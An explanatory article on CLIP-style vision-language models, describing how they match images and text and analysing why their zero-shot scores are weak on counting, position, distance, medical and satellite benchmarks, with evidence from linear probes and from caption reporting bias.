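# Why CLIP-style vision-language models do poorly at counting, spatial judgements, and medical and satellite images

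## How CLIP matches images with text, and the tasks in question

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that scores how well a piece of text fits an image. OpenAI released it in 2021 after training it on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text. A user can turn CLIP into an image classifier by listing the class names, without providing any labelled examples. According to OpenAI's *CLIP* code repository, the model matches the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs. It does so without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

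The same model often scores little better than guessing on tasks most people find easy, such as classifying images by the number of objects or by their position, orientation or distance. It is also weak on images from special equipment, such as microscope slides and satellite pictures. Later models with the same basic design share many of these weaknesses, and developers often use their image encoders to let chatbots process images. Here, "CLIP-style model" means any pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors (lists of numbers).

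### From image and caption to two vectors

The most commonly used CLIP models encode images with a Vision Transformer, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). In the name of one version, ViT-L/14, L stands for "large" and 14 is the width of an image patch in pixels.

The software first resizes and crops the picture to 224 by 224 pixels, and the encoder cuts it into 256 square patches (16 × 16), each 14 pixels wide. A learned matrix turns the 588 numbers in each patch (14 × 14 pixels in three colours) into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The encoder then adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's place in the sequence. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that these position vectors start out with no information about the two-dimensional layout. The network has to learn from its training data which patches are neighbours and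 which lie above or below others.

CLIP adds an extra vector, the class token, to the front of the sequence and passes all 257 vectors through 24 layers. In each layer, a self-attention step mixes a weighted share of the other vectors into each one, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. The output is the final class token and 256 patch features, one for each region of the image. The patch features contain about 262,000 numbers in total, but CLIP compares only the class token with text. This token is the pooled vector, which summarizes the whole image. Before the comparison, a linear projection shortens it from 1,024 to 768 numbers, and CLIP scales the result to length 1.

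CLIP processes a caption in a similar way. A tokeniser splits it into words and word fragments, up to 77 including the start and end markers. A text transformer processes the sequence, and its output at the end marker serves as a summary of the caption. CLIP also projects this vector to 768 numbers and divides the result by its length.

### The similarity score and the training loss

The similarity score of a finished image vector x and a finished text vector y is their inner product, x · y, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Because both vectors have length 1, the score is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. CLIP matches images with text only through this score, and never compares individual words of the caption with individual patches of the image.

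Contrastive pretraining raises the score of true image-caption pairs and lowers that of mismatched pairs in the same batch. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, which makes about 1.07 billion scores per batch, only 32,768 of them for true pairs. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write the loss for a batch of n pairs in this form:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

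The first fraction is the share that the true caption of image i gets among all the captions in the batch. The second is the share that the true image of caption i gets among all the images. People call the loss symmetric because it uses both shares, and it falls as they approach 1. The loss treats every other caption in the batch as wrong for the image, even one that describes it well. Zhai and colleagues concede that this assumption is noisy.

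The factor t is the inverse of the temperature, and the model learns it along with its other weights. It controls how much small differences in score matter. OpenAI's released code multiplies scores by 100, so a caption that scores 0.05 higher than another gets e⁵, or about 148, times the probability.

SigLIP, Zhai and colleagues' variant, classifies each image-caption pair separately as true or false, instead of making the pairs in a batch compete. The loss for one pair is −log σ(z(t x · y + b)), where σ is the logistic function, z is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and b is a learned bias. The bias starts at −10 because nearly all the pairs in a batch are false.

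*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) kept this loss, trained on a collection of 10 billion images and added further objectives. One trains a decoder to write captions and locate the regions they describe, using the patch features. Others, added in the last fifth of training, improve the patch features directly. The model summarises the image with a small attention layer over the patches instead of a class token. The released model does not include the decoder, so it still matches images with text by comparing one vector with another.

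### Building a classifier out of phrases

Zero-shot classification means choosing the class whose written description has the highest similarity score with the image. Suppose a user wants to sort satellite pictures into forest, river and road. The user writes one description per class, and the text encoder turns the three descriptions into three vectors, a job it has to do only once. The image encoder turns each picture into a vector, and three inner products give three scores. The software multiplies these by 100 and applies the softmax: it raises e to the power of each value and divides by the sum, so that the results add up to 100%. Here are invented scores for a picture of a road:

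| Description | Similarity score | Times 100 | After softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| a satellite photo of a forest | 0.22 | 22 | 0.5% |
| a satellite photo of a river | 0.27 | 27 | 72.7% |
| a satellite photo of a road | 0.26 | 26 | 26.8% |

The classifier wrongly answers "river", by a margin of 0.01 in the scores. If the user had instead written "a satellite photo of a highway" and that phrase had scored 0.28, the classifier would have answered correctly, with 73.0%, from the same image vector. The percentages only compare the classes on the list, so for a picture of a harbour they would still add up to 100% across forest, river and road.

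SigLIP-type models classify in the same way. *BiCLIP* (2026) describes the usual practice as a softmax over the class scores. The bias cancels out because it is the same for every class.

Web captions are more often phrases than single words, so users normally put the class name into a prompt template such as "a photo of a {}". OpenAI put a lot of manual work into the prompts behind its 2021 scores, which it published in *Prompts for Image Classification*. EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, has three templates, all variations on "a centered satellite photo of {}". RESISC45, a larger collection of aerial scenes, has eighteen. When there are several templates, users usually average the text vectors for each class into one. OpenAI also made the class names more descriptive, so EuroSAT's residential class became "residential buildings or homes or apartments". A zero-shot score therefore measures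 a model together with the phrases chosen for it, and either may be responsible for a bad score.

### The linear probe

A linear probe tests the image encoder without the class phrases. The experimenter freezes the encoder, computes a vector x for every labelled training image and fits a linear classifier to those vectors, usually by logistic regression. The probe's score for class k is wₖ · x + cₖ, with the weights wₖ and constant cₖ learned from the labelled images. The zero-shot classifier's score is t yₖ · x, where yₖ is the text vector for the class. Both scores are linear in x. If the probe uses the same x, then apart from the constant cₖ, the two classifiers differ only in where the class vectors come from.

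When a probe on the pooled vector scores high but the zero-shot classifier scores low, the vector contains the information and the text descriptions fail to pick it out, which is an access failure. When the probe also scores low, the pooled vector may lack the information, and it makes sense to train a classifier on the patch features. If that classifier succeeds, the information was lost when the patch features were combined into one vector, which is a pooling failure.

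Some of the gap between probe and zero-shot scores will exist even for a model with perfect spatial features, because labels carry information about the task as well as about the images. For example, if a task divides the horizontal position of an object into 16 strips, labelled examples show the probe where the borders lie, but a phrase like "on the left" does not.

The meaning of a probe score also depends on where the experimenter takes the image vector. The probe in OpenAI's code example uses the vector after the projection, which CLIP compares with text. For the Vision Transformer models in its 2021 evaluation, OpenAI used the vector before the projection, which in ViT-L/14 has 1,024 numbers instead of 768. A high probe score on that earlier vector does not show whether the information survives the projection.

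A low probe score is weak evidence that information is absent from a model's features, because a linear classifier can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. In *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019) adapted a network pretrained on ImageNet labels to 19 tasks, using 1,000 labelled images for each. A linear classifier on the frozen features averaged 57.3%, while fine-tuning the whole network on the same images averaged 65.6%. Part of that difference may come from new features the network learned during fine-tuning, so it does not show how much information the linear classifier missed.

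### The tasks

Those 19 tasks make up the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, or VTAB, and its three groups have become a common way of sorting vision problems. The natural group has seven tasks with ordinary photographs, including pet breeds, flowers and house numbers. The specialised group has four tasks, two with medical images and two with overhead images of the ground. The structured group has eight tasks about the layout of a scene, mostly in computer-generated images. Zhai and colleagues turned every task into classification to keep them comparable, so a model estimates distance by choosing among a few ranges. They designed VTAB for models that adapt with labelled examples, and researchers later began using it as a zero-shot test.

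Nine of the tasks matter most here. The guessing rates in the table assume that all classes are equally common. When they are not, always guessing the most common class gives higher accuracy. The last column gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that Zhai and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on each task's full set of labelled images.

| Task | What the classifier has to decide | Guessing | ResNet-50 with all labels (2019) |
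|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR counts | How many simple solid shapes, from 3 to 10, are in a computer-drawn scene | 12.5% | 100.0% |
| dSprites location | In which of 16 strips, from left to right, a flat shape lies | 6.3% | 100.0% |
| dSprites orientation | Into which of 16 ranges of angle the shape's rotation falls | 6.3% | 96.8% |
| SmallNORB azimuth | From which of 18 directions around a toy the camera views it | 5.6% | 100.0% |
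| SmallNORB elevation | From which of nine angles, 30 to 70 degrees, the camera looks down on the toy | 11.1% | 98.5% |
| KITTI distance | In which of four distance ranges the nearest vehicle is, in a frame from a moving car | 25.0% | 81.0% |
| PatchCamelyon | Whether a microscope image of lymph node tissue contains cancer that has spread | 50.0% | 87.3% |
| EuroSAT | Which of ten kinds of land use a small satellite image shows | 10.0% | 98.8% |
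| RESISC45 | Which of 45 kinds of scene, such as a harbour or a tennis court, an aerial image shows | 2.2% | 96.1% |

A network from 2019 could learn to extract most of the answers from the images when it had enough labels, so the images clearly contain them. The labelled sets ranged from 5,711 images for KITTI to 663,552 for dSprites.

People need far fewer examples. Zhai and colleagues gave human raters 20 examples of each class and no explanation of the task. The raters reached 99.0% on CLEVR counts and 86.5% on EuroSAT, but only 68.0% on PatchCamelyon, where random guessing gets 50%. Recognising metastatic tissue takes expertise, unlike counting a few shapes, so for a model that learned from the general web, a poor result on PatchCamelyon is less surprising than one on CLEVR counts.

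The tasks also differ in how easily their labels can be put into words. RESISC45's classes are mostly everyday nouns. For CLEVR counts, OpenAI used a single template, "a photo of {} objects", with the number as a numeral. It wrote whole captions for KITTI's distance ranges, such as "a photo i took with a car in the distance", and labelled the two PatchCamelyon classes "lymph node" and "lymph node containing metastatic tumor tissue". OpenAI did not include dSprites or SmallNORB in its 2021 evaluation and published no wording for them. Zero-shot testing on SmallNORB would require captions for ranges of camera angle, such as 40 to 60 degrees around from the front of a toy.

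## How far zero-shot scores fall short

OpenAI published CLIP's weak scores alongside its strong ones. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, compared zero-shot CLIP on 27 datasets with a linear probe on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. CLIP won on 16 of them. It lost clearly on the first five tasks in this table, which gives the 2021 scores of ViT-L/14 in per cent:

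| Task | Guessing | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Test images | 95% margin of the zero-shot score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR counts | 12.5 | 24.3 | 57.8 | 500 | ±3.8 |
| KITTI distance | 25.0 | 23.1 | 64.7 | 711 | ±3.1 |
| PatchCamelyon | 50.0 | 58.8 | 85.8 | 32,768 | ±0.5 |
| EuroSAT | 10.0 | 59.9 | 98.2 | 5,000 | ±1.4 |
| RESISC45 | 2.2 | 71.6 | 94.1 | 25,200 | ±0.6 |
| ImageNet, for comparison | 0.1 | 75.3 | 83.9 | 50,000 | ±0.4 |

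The raw percentages are hard to compare because random guessing scores much higher on some datasets than on others. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) describes a correction that subtracts a baseline from the score, then divides by the difference between the best possible score and the baseline. With guessing as the baseline, ViT-L/14 covers 71% of the distance to a perfect score on RESISC45, 55% on EuroSAT, 18% on PatchCamelyon and 13% on CLEVR counts. On KITTI it scores slightly below guessing. Its raw scores on EuroSAT and PatchCamelyon are almost the same, but it is mediocre on EuroSAT and only a little better than guessing on PatchCamelyon.

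### What the linear probes add

Radford and colleagues found that on most datasets, zero-shot CLIP scored 10 to 25 points below a probe trained on CLIP's own features. It came within 3 points of the probe on only five datasets, all of everyday things such as food and pets, where both scored above 90%. The gap was 22.5 points on RESISC45, 27.0 on PatchCamelyon, 33.5 on CLEVR counts, 38.3 on EuroSAT and 41.6 on KITTI.

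CLIP's features for satellite images are good, but its zero-shot classification uses them poorly. The probe scores 98.2% on EuroSAT, close to the 98.8% of a ResNet-50 that the VTAB researchers trained on all the labels. On RESISC45, a probe on CLIP's ViT-L/14 reaches 94.1%, compared with 89.9% for the best encoder from outside OpenAI. This looks like an access failure, unless the information is lost in the projection, which comes after the vector that OpenAI probed.

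OpenAI's hand-written class descriptions also contributed little on EuroSAT. Radford and colleagues estimated how many labelled images per class a linear classifier on CLIP's features needs to match the zero-shot score. The median across datasets was 5.4, and ImageNet took 16. But on EuroSAT and a set of flower species, the zero-shot classifier did worse than a linear classifier trained on a single image per class, which for EuroSAT's ten classes meant ten images in total.

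CLIP does poorly at counting and judging distance even when a linear probe is trained on its features. ViT-L/14 reaches 57.8% on CLEVR counts and 64.7% on KITTI, where the fully trained ResNet-50 got 100.0% and 81.0%. A zero-shot classifier is also linear, so Radford and colleagues treat the probe's score as a rough upper limit for zero-shot classification. By that reasoning, better prompts could close only part of the gap with the ResNet-50 on these two tasks. However, the CLEVR probe might have scored higher with more labeled images. It has 1,024 inputs, and OpenAI trained it on only 2,000 images and tested it on another 500.

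Training on captions does not seem to have made CLIP's features worse for counting than those of its rivals. The strongest ImageNet model in the comparison, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, scored 58.3% on the CLEVR probe. One version of SimCLRv2, a network that learns from images without labels or text, scored 57.2%. Neither score differs reliably from that of CLIP's ViT-L/14, which has a margin of ±4.3 points. CLIP's ViT-B/16 scored 57.1%, much higher than the 40.0% scored by a ViT-B/16 trained on the labels of the large ImageNet-21k collection.

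Several encoders of the time did beat ViT-L/14 at judging distance on KITTI. EfficientNets trained on ordinary ImageNet labels scored between about 70% and 76%, and CLIP's own ResNet-101 scored 73.6%. Features better suited to this task therefore already existed, including in a smaller CLIP model.

### Telling a low score from guessing

A score on a few hundred images is only an estimate. If a classifier is right with probability p on each of n independent test images, the 95% margin of its score is about

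$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Longjohn and colleagues use the same binomial model for the number of correct answers on VTAB's tasks. For CLEVR counts, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.243 × 0.757 / 500), or 3.8 points. The score of 24.3% is clearly above the 12.5% expected from guessing, so CLIP can count a little. PatchCamelyon has so many test images that even small differences from the 50% expected from guessing are reliable. ViT-L/14 scored above 50% there, but the smaller ViT-B/16 scored 48.1%, so swapping its two answers would have raised its accuracy to 51.9%.

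On KITTI, the margin runs from 20.0% to 26.2%. That range includes 25%, so ViT-L/14 would be indistinguishable from random guessing if the four distance classes were equally common, but they are not. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) re-tested OpenAI's two smaller Vision Transformers and reports both their accuracy and their mean per-class recall, the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes. The two figures are the same when classes are equally common. For ViT-B/32, they were 22.8% and 35.7% on KITTI, but differed by at most 1.2 points on the other four tasks.

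The most common class must hold at least 29.3% of the images. For the two averages to differ by 12.9 points, the classes with more than an equal share of the images (25%) must together exceed that share by at least 12.9 points. There can be at most three such classes, so at least one must exceed 25% by 12.9/3, or 4.3, points. A program that always chose the most common class would classify more images correctly than ViT-L/14. The scores are still not pure noise, because a constant answer has a mean recall of exactly 25% and ViT-B/32 got 35.7%, although that figure is also uncertain when some classes are small.

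Uneven class sizes may also help explain why, in 2021, KITTI accuracy was 44.0% with ViT-B/16 but only 23.1% with the larger ViT-L/14. Sampling error cannot account for a 21-point gap. The four captions are worded much alike, so their similarity scores are probably close, and a slight bias toward one caption can change the answer for many images. Accuracy then depends heavily on whether the favoured caption belongs to a common or a rare class. In the 2026 re-test, accuracy rose by 8.8 points from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16 while mean recall rose by only 1.9, which fits this explanation.

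Radford and colleagues caution that a zero-shot test may not be meaningful for a difficult task the learner has no experience with. Their example is tumour detection, the task in PatchCamelyon, which is new to almost all people and possibly to CLIP. They do not apply this caution to counting or satellite images.

### The same model in three evaluations

Three teams have tested OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on some of these tasks, and their scores differ widely. The second column of scores comes from *MIEB* (2025), the Massive Image Embedding Benchmark. The third comes from the 2026 re-test, which used the default class names and templates from CLIP benchmark, a public test suite.

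| Task | Radford and colleagues, 2021 | *MIEB*, 2025 | *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR counts | 23.4% | 21.2% | 20.8% |
| KITTI distance | 44.0% | – | 31.6% |
| PatchCamelyon | 48.1% | 49.0% | 60.2% |
| EuroSAT | 54.1% | 48.6% | 43.0% |
| RESISC45 | 65.5% | – | 53.5% |

Four of the five scores differ by 11 or 12 points between evaluations, far more than sampling error would explain. The wording of the classes is one likely reason, but probably not the only one, since the model's ImageNet score was also 4.2 points lower in 2026 than in 2021. Software or image processing may also have contributed. An improvement of a few points on EuroSAT or PatchCamelyon is therefore weak evidence of a better model unless the same team tested both models in the same way. The count score hardly changes, so the weakness at counting does not depend on one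 team's set-up.

CLIP benchmark also supplies class descriptions for the tasks that OpenAI left out. For dSprites, it uses all 32 positions and 40 angles instead of VTAB's 16 ranges, so random guessing would score 3.1% on position and 2.5% on orientation. In the 2026 re-test, ViT-B/32 scored close to chance on these tasks, with 3.4% on horizontal position and 2.4% on orientation. On SmallNORB, it scored 6.6% for the camera's direction, where guessing would get 5.6%, and 11.1% for its elevation, the same as guessing. With five attempts per image, it found the right horizontal position in dSprites 15.7% of the time, compared with 15.6% for five random guesses.

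### Newer and larger encoders

SigLIP models from 2023 narrowed the counting gap, but only in the larger sizes. *MIEB* tested several of them in the same way as OpenAI's ViT-B/16:

| Model and image width in pixels | CLEVR counts | EuroSAT | PatchCamelyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, 224 | 21.2% | 48.6% | 49.0% |
| SigLIP base, 384 | 22.0% | 40.0% | 69.2% |
| SigLIP base, 512 | 24.1% | 38.4% | 60.9% |
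| SigLIP large, 256 | 40.7% | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| SigLIP large, 384 | 33.0% | 55.1% | 52.4% |
| SigLIP so400m, 384 | 40.6% | 58.7% | 54.8% |

The base models are similar in size to CLIP's ViT-B/16 and count about as badly. The best larger models score around 41%, well above chance but below the 57.8% that a linear probe on ViT-L/14 reached in 2021. Higher resolution does not reliably improve counting, since the large model scored almost 8 points lower at 384 pixels than at 256.

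The other two tasks show less progress. SigLIP's EuroSAT scores improve with model size, but the base versions score below CLIP's ViT-B/16, and the largest model does no better than ViT-L/14 did in OpenAI's test. On PatchCamelyon, a base model scores highest of the six, and the larger ones score close to chance. Since the larger and generally more capable models do worse, the pattern suggests that scores depend more on how each model happens to encode two medical phrases than on how well it recognizes tissue.

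More web data of the usual kind does not fix counting either. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* continued training OpenAI's two smaller models with five passes over 11 million web image-caption pairs, in separate runs with CLIP's loss, SigLIP's loss and a new loss that ranks all the pairs in a batch together. With each loss, ViT-B/16 improved from 43.0% to between 50.8% and 55.5% on EuroSAT, and by about 3 to 4 points on RESISC45. Its count score stayed between 19.5% and 21.3%, and its KITTI accuracy fell from 31.6% to about 15%. ViT-B/32's count score fell from 25.2% to about 19%. The dSprites and SmallNORB scores stayed close to chance throughout.

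Good results on everyday objects are a poor guide to how the encoders that followed SigLIP do on these tasks. *GoldiCLIP* (2026) describes SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder as state of the art and well ahead of models trained on 30 million images. Its comparison covers ten datasets of food, vehicles, pets, textures and similar subjects, none of which tests counting, distance, medical images or satellite images. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) leaves 11 VTAB tasks out of its zero-shot tests on the grounds that models are known to do no better than random guessing on them. It uses CLEVR counts and KITTI only for linear probes. That reason is out of date for counting, since SigLIP's 41% is more than three times the guessing rate. Leaving the task out also hides whether a new model has improved on it.

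Scale helps with object recognition. In *GoldiCLIP*'s comparison, a SigLIP model trained on 30 million images averages 49.6% over the ten datasets, while one trained on 10 billion averages 78.1%. When Radford and colleagues increased computing power 44-fold across five ResNet versions of CLIP, the average error fell smoothly, but results on single datasets were much noisier. Across three of their models, ResNet-101, the larger ResNet-50x16 and ViT-L/14, accuracy rises from 62.2% to 70.5% to 75.3% on ImageNet and from 33.1% to 40.3% to 59.9% on EuroSAT, but on CLEVR counts it falls from 28.1% to 17.6%, then rises to 24.3%.

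*UniBench* (Al-Tahan, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 60 vision-language models on more than 50 benchmarks, from object recognition to counting and spatial awareness. More data and larger models improved object recognition but did little for visual reasoning or for relations between objects, where higher-quality data and purpose-built training objectives helped more. SigLIP's counting scores are a partial exception, because they improve with model size, though not steadily. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) argues that scale alone cannot make up for what people leave out of their captions.

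## What web captions leave out

CLIP-style models learn only from the pictures people put on the web and the text beside them. They can do poorly at a task because the web has few images of the right kind, such as slides of lymph node tissue, or because it has plenty of images but their captions don't mention the property the task tests. Photographs of three dogs are common, but the owner is more likely to mention the breed or the occasion than the number of dogs. Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for this tendency to leave out what seems obvious or irrelevant.

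### Rare concepts

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how a model's accuracy on a concept depends on how often the concept appears in its training data. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly nouns such as "tench" and "butterfly", from 27 test sets and counted the matching image-caption pairs in four training collections, which range from 3 million to 400 million pairs. A pair matched only if its caption contained the word, in any grammatical form, and RAM++, an image-tagging model, detected the concept in the picture.

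Across ten CLIP models, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the frequency f:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f$$

Each further gain of b percentage points therefore takes ten times as many training pairs. The average zero-shot accuracies of three of the models give an idea of the size of b:

| Training pairs with the concept | ResNet-50, 3 million pairs | ViT-B/32, 400 million pairs | ViT-L/14, 400 million pairs |
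|---|---|---|---|
| None found | 5.1% | 47.4% | 60.4% |
| 1 to 10 | 13.9% | 46.4% | 58.9% |
| 10 to 100 | 20.2% | 50.5% | 62.4% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 32.9% | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 44.3% | 65.0% | 76.7% |

The two models trained on 400 million pairs score about 4 to 9 points lower when a concept is ten times rarer, and the ResNet-50 scores 6 to 13 points lower. The drops are uneven, so the straight line is only an approximation. ViT-L/14 beats ViT-B/32 by 12 or 13 points in every row, so the larger model is better at both rare and common concepts but depends on frequency just as much. The first row probably reflects missed matches, since Udandarao and colleagues describe their counts as noisy.

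A collection with many pictures of a concept is also more likely to contain near copies of the test images, which could explain the higher accuracy on frequent concepts. Udandarao and colleagues tested a model trained on a set of 200 million pairs from which the 50 million most similar to test images had been removed. Its accuracy was much lower, but the trend remained. The trend also held for models trained on 30 million computer-generated images with a different mix of concepts, and it appeared when concepts were counted from captions alone. The tagger, RAM++, therefore cannot be its only source, although it may overlook concepts that are hard to see, which would give them both low counts and low accuracy.

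More direct evidence comes from changing the training mix. In *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*, Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2026) controlled which concepts entered each training batch and got better results on tests of rare concepts. However, *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) found that CLIP copes better with unbalanced data than networks trained on class labels, so difficulty with rare concepts is not specific to learning from captions.

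Newer models also do better on rare objects. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, many of them birds and aircraft. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 45.3% on it, 30 points below its ImageNet score. The best of the 40 models they tested, a ViT-H/14 trained on a filtered web collection, scored 71.9%, 12 points below its ImageNet score.

The 17 classification datasets behind the trend do not test counting, position or distance, and only EuroSAT has images taken with specialized equipment.

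### Rare kinds of image

Concept counts also don't distinguish ground-level photos from satellite images. A river photographed from the bank and one photographed from orbit both count as "river", although they look very different.

CLIP can do poorly on kinds of images that are almost absent from its training data, such as the small images of handwritten digits in MNIST. In OpenAI's 2021 tests, zero-shot CLIP classified only 88% of these digits correctly. Logistic regression on the raw pixels did better, but it was trained on labelled digits, so the comparison mainly shows how easy the task is. OpenAI searched CLIP's training data for images resembling MNIST and found almost none. CLIP did well on digitally rendered text, which is common on the web, so the problem is probably the unfamiliar look of the MNIST images. OpenAI also found no near-duplicates of CLEVR's computer-drawn scenes in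 the training data.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested the effect of image type in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) by training small CLIP models on datasets of about the same size but with different shares of sketches, clip art, paintings and other styles. A model trained almost entirely on photographs classified 19.5% of the test sketches correctly. Accuracy rose to 30.1% when the training data included other kinds of drawing and painting but no sketches, and to 44.3% when it also included sketches of the tested classes. Because the researchers controlled the mix of images, the differences in accuracy can be attributed to the training data.

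Adding images of the right kind can lower accuracy if they cover only some classes. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some classes to the training data and tested the model on sketches of others, accuracy was 28.1%, slightly worse than with no sketches at all. They suspected that the model had learned to assign every sketch to one of the classes it had seen as sketches. Sketches of things outside the list of possible answers raised accuracy to 36.9%. A general model whose training data includes satellite images of only a few kinds of place might make the same mistake, though this experiment didn't test that.

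The linear probes on satellite images showed that rarity in the training data need not damage a model's image features. For these images, the missing image-caption pairs seem to hurt mainly the model's ability to match pictures with phrases.

### Rare combinations

A model may also recognise two things separately but fail when they appear together. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how much more often two words share a caption than their separate frequencies would predict. They then generated 200,000 images, each pairing an ImageNet object with something else. A CLIP model's accuracy in recognising the object was 14 percentage points lower in the 5% of images with the least associated pairs than in the 5% with the most associated. Much larger models reduced the gap by little more than a point.

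Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, reached a more favourable result. Their models found photographs from captions almost equally well whether or not the objects had occurred together in training, and how often each object appeared there predicted success. However, the researchers counted a search as successful if a correct photograph appeared anywhere in the first ten results, whereas Qu and Xie required the right class to rank first. Both studies concern objects that are visible in some part of the picture. No single part of a picture shows "three" or "left of", so neither result applies directly to counting or position.

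### Why people omit counts and positions

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues explain the omissions with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers try to be relevant and clear and to say no more than the listener needs. Someone who posts a picture of two pets will write "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" gives the cat undue importance and leaves unclear whose left is meant. Counting six cats takes effort, and few readers care about the exact number, so "a group of cats" is enough.

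Kamath and colleagues searched LAION-2B, an open collection of about two billion image-caption pairs from the web, for the phrases "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of", and for the numbers two to ten in words or digits. The position phrases appeared in 0.3% of captions and the numbers in 8.8%. The team then checked 100 matches of each kind by hand, because a phrase like "jeans under $25" describes a price, not a position. After correcting for such matches, they estimated that 0.1% of captions state a visible position and 1.7% a visible count. In COCO, a collection of everyday photographs captioned by paid annotators, the figures are 3.7% and 10.4%.

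These are rough estimates. With only 100 captions checked, the figure for counts could be between about 1.0% and 2.4%. The short list of position phrases leaves out "above", "below" and "behind", so the true share of captions with some spatial information must be higher than 0.1%.

By these estimates, LAION-2B's two billion captions still include about 2 million with a position and 34 million with a count. CLIP models recognise many objects after a few thousand examples, so the shortage cannot be the whole explanation. Kamath and colleagues reply that the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of captions, and that colours are easier to learn because black shoes and a black horse share a visible property. That is plausible, but it attributes part of the problem to how hard these words are to learn rather than how rare they are.

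### Larger models and more captions

If people everywhere leave the same things out of captions, collecting more captions will not help much. Kamath and colleagues tested this on OpenCLIP models, which are open versions of CLIP trained on LAION. Their position test has 412 photographs, each showing two household objects and paired with four captions that give different spatial relations between them. Their counting test has 507 web images, each paired with nine captions such as "3 light bulbs".

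| OpenCLIP model, from small to large | Position (guessing: 25.0%) | Counting (guessing: 11.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 30.6% | 43.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 27.7% | 48.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 28.4% | 64.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | 26.0% | 60.0% |
| ViT-g/14 | 28.4% | 59.0% |

On 412 images, random guessing would usually score between 21% and 29%. Only the smallest model scored above that range. Counting accuracy is well above chance and improves with model size up to ViT-L/14, then levels off.

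Kamath and colleagues also drew scaling curves from 32 models that differed in size, number of training pairs (80 million to 2 billion) and length of training. With more computing power, errors fell steeply on ImageNet, slowly on the counting test and not at all on the position test. Reaching human accuracy at counting would take several orders of magnitude more computing power if the curve continued. The researchers concede that such curves are hypotheses and may break down at much larger scales. All 32 models were also trained on LAION, so the curves predict the effect of more captions of the same kind and cannot rule out progress from different captions.

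The counting scores probably overstate how well the models count. The test images come from LAION, so the models may have seen them in training. Kamath and colleagues shortened the captions to keep models from recalling the originals, but did not change the images. Each image is also in the test because someone thought the number worth mentioning in a caption, which suggests that the number is easy to notice. OpenAI's CLIP did far worse on CLEVR's computer-generated scenes, which have no web captions.

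Captions from other languages did not help either. A ViT-B/32 whose training data included translated captions scored 27.4% on position and 23.3% on counting. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages leave out details of position and number. That would explain why scores did not improve, but not why counting accuracy fell by 20 points. If the multilingual model's training data contained fewer of the test images, that could account for some of the fall.

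### Asking people for more

People can supply the missing information when asked. Kamath and colleagues paid annotators to describe the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. Two of these came from the makers of training data for the generative vision-language models LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo. In a further test, annotators captioned 50 of the photographs under COCO's instructions, but with a minimum of 50 words instead of 8.

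| Instructions | Captions with a position | Captions with a count |
|---|---|---|
| COCO: no request for either | 8% | 23% |
| LLaVA-1.5: asks for both | 17% | 38% |
| PixMo, the data for Molmo: asks for both | 21% | 43% |
| Kamath and colleagues: asks for both, and for negations and time | 14% | 39% |
| COCO, at least 50 words | 20% | 50% |

The annotators could evidently describe counts and positions, but left them out by default. Kamath and colleagues argue that longer captions can't replace specific requests, because the long captions contained no negations or references to time. For counts and positions, however, longer captions worked about as well as specific requests. Most of the counts were "two", partly because few of the photographs showed more than two of anything, so even captions that included counts would give a model little practice with larger numbers.

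The study establishes why the information is missing from captions, but the evidence that its absence causes the models' failures is mostly correlational. Models handle small numbers better than large ones, and "on" and "under" better than "left" and "right", which matches how often captions use these words. But small numbers are also easier to see at a glance, and "left" and "right" are more ambiguous. There is some experimental evidence for counting, which researchers have improved by training models on data chosen for its counts.

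### New captions for old images

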